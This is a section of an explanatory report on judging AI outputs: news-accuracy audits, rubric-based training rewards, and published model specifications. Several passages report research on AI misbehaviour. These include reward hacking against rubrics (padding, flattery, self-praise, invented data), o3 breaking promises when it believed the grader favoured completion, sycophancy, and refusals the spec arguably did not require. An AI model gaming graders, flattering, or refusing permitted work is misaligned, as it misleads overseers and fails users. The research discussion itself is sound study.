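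Most faulty answers look more credible than this one. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which ordinary readers are unlikely to spend. Many people assume that AI news summaries are accurate, according to BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*, which draws on a survey of 2,000 British adults. A vote among such readers would mostly measure how convincing the answers looked.

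Part of the audit's advantage therefore comes from the checking rather than the criteria. A journalist who spent hours on each of two answers could vote for the more accurate one. But an outsider would see only the vote, whereas the audit records each fault so that others can verify it.

An overall vote can be better at weighing faults against one another. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. In the headline figure, an answer like that counts the same as a correct answer without a link, though almost any voter would prefer the correct one.

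The EBU and BBC have also listed the faults in a published toolkit for AI developers. Some entries are specific, such as made-up links and false claims that a broadcaster has not covered a story. Others are as open to interpretation as anything in the newsroom guides, including "Not adhering to journalistic ethics or standards".

### Whether the graders agreed

The report has no figure for how often two journalists gave an answer the same rating. The closest evidence is how much ratings varied between broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers to the core questions in each language it covered.

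| Significant problems | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 26% | 67% |
| Sources | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion and fact | 1% | 17% |

With 120 answers, chance alone would seldom move a broadcaster's result more than nine percentage points from the average of 45%, so much of this variation must have other causes. The assistants may do worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may grade more strictly. The EBU and BBC accept that both could have contributed, and warn that the study was not designed to compare countries. Separating the two causes would have required journalists from different newsrooms to grade some of the same answers.

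To make the grading consistent, the organizers gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues for each question. Project teams then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and was in the right category. This would have removed false alarms, but the teams checked the "no issues" ratings less thoroughly, so issues that a journalist missed were more likely to go undetected.

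The study also lacks a human comparison, since nobody graded short news reports by journalists on the same criteria. Hwang's assessors, by contrast, graded the original authors' abstracts alongside ChatGPT's. The report acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make errors of these kinds, so the 45% would be more informative next to a figure for the broadcasters' own work.

### How the questions could have affected the result

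The organizers took questions that people had typed into search engines and picked the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not consider how difficult the questions were, so they probably did not choose them to embarrass the assistants. But the overall share of answers with significant problems depends on which questions were included. Excluding problems with sources, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of those about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar.

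The wording of the prompts is a more serious concern. Each broadcaster opened its questions with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster in its text without using the broadcaster's articles. Such unsupported or unverifiable attributions appeared in 54% of Gemini's answers and at most 4% of any other assistant's. The request may therefore have inflated both Gemini's figure for sourcing problems and the overall 45%, but it can't explain factual errors such as naming the wrong pope.

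### The broadcasters' interest

The graders' employers compete with AI assistants for attention. In their report, they warn that AI answers may divert readers from publishers, and they ask regulators to consider making public broadcasters' content more prominent. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part through two of its services, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. One of the six questions also protects the broadcasters directly, because it concerns opinions that readers might attribute to them.

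The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, which limits favoritism between the four companies but would not stop the journalists from grading all AI answers too harshly. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants away from some of their content, which should have helped the assistants. Outsiders can easily confirm many of the published faults. I think the broadcasters' interest in the outcome is a good reason to doubt where the graders drew the line between "some" and "significant", but a weak reason to doubt that the faults existed. In a report for the BBC, Elliott suggested that regular evaluations "may sit best with a regulator or research institute", but the broadcasters graded the second round themselves.

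Reuters instructs its journalists to give the subjects of allegations a chance to respond. The October report has no section for replies from the four AI companies. It does cite OpenAI researchers, who say assistants rarely express uncertainty because training and evaluation reward guessing instead. The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the first round.

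One of the participants has since published a more favorable result. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news. They wrote queries based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is narrower than the October study, and an answer could pass it while misquoting a source or leaving out the context.

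## Written rubrics used as the training reward

The broadcasters' journalists graded answers after AI assistants had written them. Since 2025, many researchers have instead used written criteria during training, rewarding a model for meeting them. The rubric serves the same purpose as the reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on labelers' choices, but anyone can read the rubric.

### From criteria to a number

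Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions that often call for an explanation as well as a right answer. Their method has four steps:

1. A stronger model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric for that question, usually with seven or eight criteria. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid).
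2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An LLM judge checks each answer against the criteria, and a formula combines its verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training procedure makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric labels the formula and the 150 figure as essential, an explanation of why the first dose should be partial as important, and an interpretation of one of the blood values as optional.

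The reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, so the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. The researchers chose weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.

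The American standard for abstracts could supply a small rubric of this kind. The standard doesn't rank its content elements, so the labels below are only an illustration.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the main results | Essential | 1.0 |
| States the conclusions | Essential | 1.0 |
| Adds no claims that aren't in the article | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| States the purpose | Important | 0.7 |
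| Describes the methods | Important | 0.7 |
| Has no more than 250 words | Optional | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 4.6. The standard's model abstract about tungsten carbide has no conclusion, so it loses 1 point. If the judge accepts that the title makes the purpose clear and finds no other fault, the abstract earns the remaining 3.6 points, for a reward of 0.78 instead of 1.

Suppose the policy writes another abstract of the tungsten carbide article that includes a conclusion but skips the methods. It earns 3.9 points, or 0.85, so training would favor it over the first. An editor who cares more about methods than conclusions could swap those two weights. The first abstract would then get 0.85 and the second 0.78, even though the abstracts and the judge's verdicts are the same.

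A third abstract might leave out the purpose and run to 300 words. Under the original weights it would lose 0.7 and 0.3 points and get 0.78, the same reward as the abstract with no conclusion. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that weighted sums have this weakness because different patterns of met and unmet criteria can earn the same reward. An outsider with the judge's verdicts could distinguish the two failures, but the policy can't.

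An abstract would lose 0.9 points for an invented result, slightly less than for omitting the conclusion. Most editors would reject an abstract with an invented result, however complete it was, but in a weighted sum, points from other criteria can offset the penalty unless someone adds a rule that fails any such abstract.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They didn't have to choose numerical weights, and this method produced the best results overall. It is harder to audit, though, because an outsider can read the criteria but can't see which ones lowered the rating.

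### What the criteria added

The table shows how models trained in different ways scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote the grading rubrics.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
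| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The reference answers account for much of the improvement. Showing them to the judge raised the score by about eight points, and turning them into rubrics added another four. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" ratings made with a reference answer, but in their table it is only 0.3 points ahead.

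*AMARIS* (2026) reports a similar gap. Removing the explicit criteria while keeping the same judge and reference answers lowered the trained model's score by 2.0 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing. The study's rubrics also changed during training, which may have contributed to the gap.

In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. That can't explain the results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where training on rubrics beat training on ratings given without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms.

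Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and those trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so including more criteria helped more than weighting them by importance did.

Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfalls because predicting mistakes takes experience of the field. One of their printed examples seems to be worded backwards. The pitfall for the bicarbonate question describes the mistake itself, failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, so a positive weight would reward an answer for making it.

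### Whether one list can serve every document

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using the same list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every question. It did worse than the model trained with rubrics written for each question. They suggest this is because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and how answers to it usually fail.

This may count less against professional standards than it seems to. They apply the same list to every document, but the standard for abstracts was written for one kind of text, so it is more specific than "response is concise".

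Some evidence suggests that a list for one kind of text can be specific enough. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write video scripts. Training with a fixed list of six criteria for each type of video, such as live action, led to an average score of 72.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training with a separate fixed rubric for each request. The difference is small, but the individual rubrics had no advantage. The researchers had made the shared lists by summarizing the individual rubrics, which a model had based on differences between actual scripts. The CONSORT group likewise drew on published abstracts for its checklist.

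People could also use a standard as a guide for writing specific criteria. For the tungsten carbide article, the requirement "results" might become "reports that tungsten carbide outperformed platinum at the voltages fuel cells use". Someone still has to decide which results should have a criterion, and researchers have tried three ways of deciding.

One way to write a rubric is to take the criteria from a good answer, as Gunjal and colleagues did. *G-CARL* (2026) does the same for explanations of medical reports, weighting each item by its clinical importance. The checklist specifies what an explanation should cover and leaves the wording open. A rubric for an abstract could be based on an expert's abstract, but it would then reflect that expert's choices.

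When the reference answer has little detail, the model has to make up the rest of the rubric. For a question about dissolving boric acid, the reference answer is one sentence stating that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, and one that it treats as important is explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That word comes from the question and is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

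A checklist can also start from failures. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had four small models respond to each instruction, then had a larger model list all the ways the responses could fail. Training on these checklists worked better than training on checklists drawn from the instruction alone, with scores of 75.3% and 72.8% on FollowBench, which tests whether a model meets every requirement in a prompt. An abstracting service could similarly collect bad drafts of an abstract and list what each left out.

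*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to applying a standard. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, wrote a "meta-rubric", a general guide to choosing and weighting criteria. An LLM judge reads the guide and two answers, lists how the answers differ, and writes criteria for that pair. It then scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average.

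Experts wrote the first version of the guide, and an automated search then revised it to better match about 2,000 human choices. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, the revision raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better answer, from 85.4% to 90.7%. Writing the criteria before the judge had seen the two answers lowered accuracy to 86.2%.

A general guide can produce useful specific criteria, but these are written after the answers, with a separate list for each pair, whereas a human abstractor working from a standard knows the requirements in advance. An outsider can read the criteria for any one decision but would have to compare many lists to find out whether the judge applies the guide consistently.

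### Rubrics against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues used their checklists to choose between pairs of answers. For each item, a judge scored both answers from 0 to 100, and where possible a small program also checked the item. The answer with the higher weighted average was treated as the preferred one in training. In other runs, they used two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred answers instead. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

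| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM | Same judge, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

Checklists were the only method that improved on the starting model in all five tests. On IFEval, which mostly covers format requirements, checklists gained about a point while both reward models lost about one. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the Skywork reward model did better than checklists on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Those two tests compare whole answers and the other three check specific requirements, so each method did best on the tests that most resemble its own way of grading.

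The last column may be the fairest comparison, because the judge was the same and its prompt was nearly the same. Without a checklist, training lowered the scores on three of the four tests in the table.

The checklists predicted which answer people prefer less accurately than the reward models did. On the hard chat questions in an earlier version of RewardBench, Skywork picked the right answer 89.9% of the time and the checklists 80.7%. A grader can therefore match people's choices less often and still be better to train on for some purposes.

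Jia and colleagues replaced the reward model in their company's training process with their rubric system and kept everything else the same. Across five tests, the average score was 71.3 with the rubrics and 68.4 with the reward model. Most of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, the score was one point higher with the reward model. When the judge used the rubrics to score each answer alone instead of comparing two, the average across the five tests was 69.4.

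### Summarizers trained on written criteria

None of these comparisons tested summarization, so they don't show whether a rubric would have done better than OpenAI's reward model on Reddit posts. Other researchers have used written criteria to train or grade summarizers, and the criteria differ a good deal.

*SibylSense* (2026) presents a method for learning rubrics and tests it on summaries of government reports. The judge compares two summaries with a reference summary, which it treats as the "gold standard". It penalizes missing or distorted points, and also added points, "even if they appear in the report". One writer's choices therefore determine what a summary should include, and a summary loses marks for including an important fact that the writer overlooked.

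*SUMONE* (2026) avoids choosing important facts at all. It trains a model to summarize the long work histories of AI agents. A second model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the history with the help of the summary, and the reward is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{i \in \Omega} (r_i + p_i) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks. For each block, $r_i$ is the share of its content that the second model recovered, and $p_i$ is the share of the reconstruction that is correct. The last term penalizes length, as a fraction of the maximum $L_{\text{max}}$, because otherwise the policy might copy most of the history. If λ were 0.4, a summary of half the maximum length would lose 0.2. Adding a sentence would raise the reward only if it improved the reconstruction by more than the added length penalty. This reward penalizes omissions without a list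 of required facts, but it weights every hidden block equally.

For clinical notes, researchers have used criteria closer to a professional standard. *ASCRIBE* (2026) trains small models to write notes in Thai with five separate rewards, including ones for the required format, completeness, and statements that the transcript supports. Separate rewards for completeness and accuracy let the developers see whether a change in training reduced omissions but added unsupported statements.

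*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a fixed checklist of nine elements that a clinical note should document, such as the chief complaint, medications, vital signs and a follow-up plan. An LLM judge scores each element from 0 to 2. The paper treats this checklist as a surrogate, an imperfect stand-in for the quality the researchers care about, and deals with how to limit a model's exploitation of it.

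Although the checklist is a reasonable standard, using it as a reward could encourage false notes because it has no option for elements that don't apply. If nobody measured the patient's blood pressure or pulse, an accurate note could get 0 for vital signs, and the policy could gain two points by inventing readings. The judge has the transcript and might detect this, but its instructions cover only whether the note documents each element.

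### Recovering criteria from people's choices

Developers who already have thousands of preference comparisons can try to work backwards to the criteria. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) sets this up as a search for a short list of written principles, called a constitution, from which a model can reconstruct the original choices:

$$\max_{c} \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o, \, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |c| \le n$$

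Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices and $p_M(c)$ is the set of choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, which can have at most $n$ principles. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. A language model proposes principles that might explain the comparisons. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them and discards those that do poorly.

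*Auto-Rubric* (2025) writes criteria for individual comparisons of text and compresses them into a small core set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to images. For each pair, a model writes five rubrics that might explain why a person preferred one image. A separate step tests whether each rubric leads to the same choice the person made. If it doesn't, the model revises it, and after a set number of failures the method discards it. The model then combines the remaining rubrics into one.

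The combined rubric made judges moderately more accurate. On a large set of human choices between images, it raised GPT-5's agreement with people from 72.4% to 76.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 76.6% to 78.3%. The best reward model trained for the task reached 76.9%, so only Gemini with the rubric beat it.

A rubric may match a person's choice without including their reason for it. Some of OpenAI's labelers preferred the summary of the wedding post that mentioned both the dress and the bridal party. "Mentions the bridal party" and "covers more than one of the poster's worries" would both match that choice, but they would lead to different choices between summaries of other posts.

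A useless rubric can also easily pass the test by accident. GPT-5 agreed with people on 72% of the image pairs without a rubric, so if it ignored the rubric and used its own judgment, the rubric could pass about 72% of the time. Testing on new comparisons would eliminate many such rubrics, but two criteria that usually go together, such as coverage and length, might both still pass.

Some systems are designed only to predict which answer is preferred. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes rubrics and another uses them to judge, and both learn from whether the final verdict matches the preferred answer. That reward does not favor rubrics that people would recognize as their reasons. *C2* (2026) shows how easily rubrics can either help or mislead a judge. It generated rubrics for 5,000 comparisons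 and obtained at least one of each kind for 98% of the comparisons with one model and 93% with another.

To find out whether a criterion explains people's choices, researchers would have to change only the feature it describes and see whether the choices change. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models this way by adding a question to the end of a summary. The same kind of edit would work for testing human labelers.

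Recovered criteria can be useful even if they only predict the labelers' choices and don't explain them. A developer who finds "is longer" on the list can delete it before training, whereas removing a preference for length from a reward model is much harder. Once a judge uses the list to set the reward, the list also describes what the policy is supposed to learn, whether or not the original labelers had those criteria in mind.

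### How models exploit rubrics

Training against a rubric can lead to overoptimization, much as training against a reward model can. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained models on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts.

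To measure judge error, the researchers counted how often all three checkers rejected the credit on criteria where the policy had just begun to earn it.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's learning late in training was mostly learning to get credit its answers didn't deserve. The training reward kept rising, so the problem wasn't visible in it. On HealthBench, the score of the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain.

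The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for about a third of the total. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. In grading an abstract of a clinical trial, for example, a judge could give credit for the numbers randomized *and* analyzed when the abstract has only one of them, take silence about harms to mean that there were none, or accept "significantly better" as an effect size. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

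A better judge doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. The three checkers compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

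| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

LLM judges usually favor longer answers, but here, without a rubric, they preferred the shorter ones. This makes it harder to dismiss their verdicts as the kind of opinion that rubrics are supposed to replace. The drop in factual correctness is also hard to attribute to taste. However, the checkers are still models, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setup.

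The likely cause is that most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something. In a sample of 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues classified 90.2% of the rubric weight as rewarding presence, such as mentioning a fact or adding a disclaimer. Another 8.6% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but it met a slightly smaller share of the others. As the answers grew longer, they contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers note that these are correlations and that they haven't tested the explanation by changing the rubrics.

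Professional standards may be better balanced in this respect. The American standard limits length, bans added claims and warns against exaggeration. In the small rubric for abstracts, the length limit and the ban on added claims account for 26% of the weight. Such rules would penalize the padding that Mahmoud's team found.

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, a model sometimes exploited the checklists by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required the response to address the request directly without excessive or off-topic information. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other tricks, including flattery and answers that praise their own quality.

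Adding a criterion may not be enough if the scoring stays the same. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with made-up statistics. Even with a new criterion about evidence, a judge that scores on a sliding scale may rate the response highly. A penalty for that specific flaw works better, though penalties can punish an answer too heavily for a single fault.

### When every answer passes

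A rubric criterion can also stop being useful once the policy has learned to meet it. In step 4 of Gunjal and colleagues' method, only differences in reward within the group of answers matter. If all 16 abstracts state their purpose, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects training. Tian and colleagues call such a criterion saturated.

Their method replaces a criterion during training whenever all eight scripts for a request get full marks on it. A model compares the scripts and writes a new criterion about a difference that the rubric doesn't yet cover. The other criteria stay as they are. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the required elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got none because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure and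 never explained the supernatural events.

| Rubric | Average script score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| New criteria reward good qualities | 74.0 |
| New criteria penalize flaws | 75.8 |

In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, people preferred the script from the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in the other 9. These human judgments matter because GPT-5.4 had both written the new criteria and given the scores in the table. The flaw-based version's success also fits Mahmoud's finding that rubrics contain too few criteria aimed at flaws.

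*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise adds criteria as training proceeds and reports improvements of up to eight percentage points over fixed, human-written rubrics.

Professional standards change much more slowly than a rubric revised during training. An editor still needs the rule about stating the purpose even when every regular contributor follows it, because the next author may not. In training, a rule that every output follows gives the model nothing to learn from, though dropping the rule might let the model stop following it. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still mostly met the earlier requirements. Revising the rubric also makes the training harder to audit, because an outsider would need every version and a record of when each applied.

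### Learning to please the grader

Even with a complete rubric and an accurate judge, a high score doesn't show why a model meets the criteria. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were doing what their developers wanted or what the models expected a grader to reward. The two usually look the same in training, because the grader is supposed to reward what the developers want.

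The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

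| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. In a wider set of coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

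The result from Højmark and colleagues limits what an outsider can conclude from a rubric. Suppose a model learns to report harms in every trial abstract because the rubric requires it. The outsider can read the rule and confirm that the abstracts follow it. But if the model reports harms only to score well with a grader, it might stop when it infers that nobody is checking or that the grader now rewards good news. Højmark and colleagues didn't study rubrics in particular, and a model can also learn to aim for high scores from a reward model.

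## Published behavior specifications for AI assistants

A training rubric usually covers one question or one kind of text. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more general descriptions of how their assistants should behave. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026.

### Rules and character

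OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the core of the spec as a "chain of command", which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. Rules at the top, such as those against helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever a user or developer wants. Most of the others are defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast.

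OpenAI uses defaults to handle underspecified tasks. The assistant can change its default tone if it infers from context that the user wants a different one, but only an explicit instruction can change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

Anthropic's constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic prefers judgment to rules partly because a narrow rule may teach a model more than intended. In the constitution's example, a model learns to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person. This might also teach the model that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about people.

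Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. When it helps a journalist, for example, it should check facts and sources as an exemplary journalist would. So Claude should presumably follow something like Reuters' rule on altering quotes, although the constitution doesn't include such a rule.

### Fewer rules about style

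On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI kept the chain of command but removed most of the detailed style guidance. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's change log, style should now depend more on users' preferences.

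Earlier versions could be very specific about style. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule that refusals should typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology and statement that the assistant can't comply, and should never be preachy. The rule also lists phrases to avoid, such as "I regret to inform you". The first draft (OpenAI, 2024) also set a default for length, favoring thorough answers but discouraging redundant text because it wastes the user's time and the developer's money.

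The October version relies on broader principles. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A checker can count the sentences in a refusal, but to judge whether a summary follows professional norms, they must first decide which norms are relevant. The CONSORT checklist would be a good candidate for a summary of a clinical trial, but there may be no equivalent for a summary of a Reddit post.

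*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Some old rules had also become unnecessary, such as one telling models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

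That example supports dropping rules that help a model reach a goal everyone shares, such as a correct sum, because a more capable model can discover for itself that writing out the steps prevents errors. Even that model would need information about a particular reader to know whether they want a summary of 50 words or 250, since both lengths are reasonable. The October version has a new section on using conversations, memories and other context to infer people's preferences. In March, OpenAI had itself argued that intelligence doesn't determine which tradeoffs between values a model should make.

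Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and objected that some of the retired guidance was not about style, including whole sections that told the assistant to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz also found that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases.

### How the text enters training

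Developers need a way to train a model on a published specification, since publishing it doesn't change the model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model writes a response, criticizes it against a written principle, and revises it. The developers then train the model to produce the revised responses. Next, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers train a reward model on these choices. This second stage closely resembles how OpenAI trained its Reddit summarizer, except that a model with a written principle replaces the human labelers.

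Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules. A model is given a request and the relevant rules, and writes out reasoning that applies the rules, followed by an answer. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. In a further round of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers.

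OpenAI also intended the first Model Spec as guidance for the people who rate outputs. But other training signals can conflict with the specification. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec, and that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals.

### Conflicts and gaps

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where the Model Spec doesn't settle what an assistant should do. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations. For each pair, a model wrote requests that made it hard to honor both values. In one request, someone about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut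 costs by 50%.

The team collected responses from 12 models and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored either value. They treated requests with widely varying scores as possible signs of a fault in the text. Three models from different companies then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table gives the majority verdicts on 1,000 requests of each kind.

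| Verdict on the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which the 12 models disagreed | Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| None clearly complied | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five models try different responses and none complies with the specification, the specification is probably at fault. They support this with selected examples, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from the specification and how many from the models. In one example, all the models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers cite the Model Spec principle that no topic is off limits. If that principle applies, the models broke a fairly clear rule.

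The judges' disagreements are better evidence of ambiguity. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed one. OpenAI's o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Both had the same text and response, but they disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate. The American standard for abstracts avoids that question by requiring certain content as well as forbidding false claims.

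Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a fault. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and a contradiction will go unnoticed if they all resolve it the same way. The researchers therefore examined only the text. They split a version from before the October reorganization into 405 rules, recorded when each applies and what it requires, and grouped related rules that had the same authority. To report a conflict, a language model had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the problem.

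The researchers confirmed five of the 13 conflicts the model flagged. In one, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. Under one rule, the assistant should not make changes the user didn't request, but under another, code meant for use should run. The assistant can't leave a note about the error either, because the user wants only code.

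Even this conflict is debatable, because under the second rule code should "typically" be free of syntax errors, and a reader could treat this case as an exception. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them. Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, but the method may have missed others.

### Whether models comply

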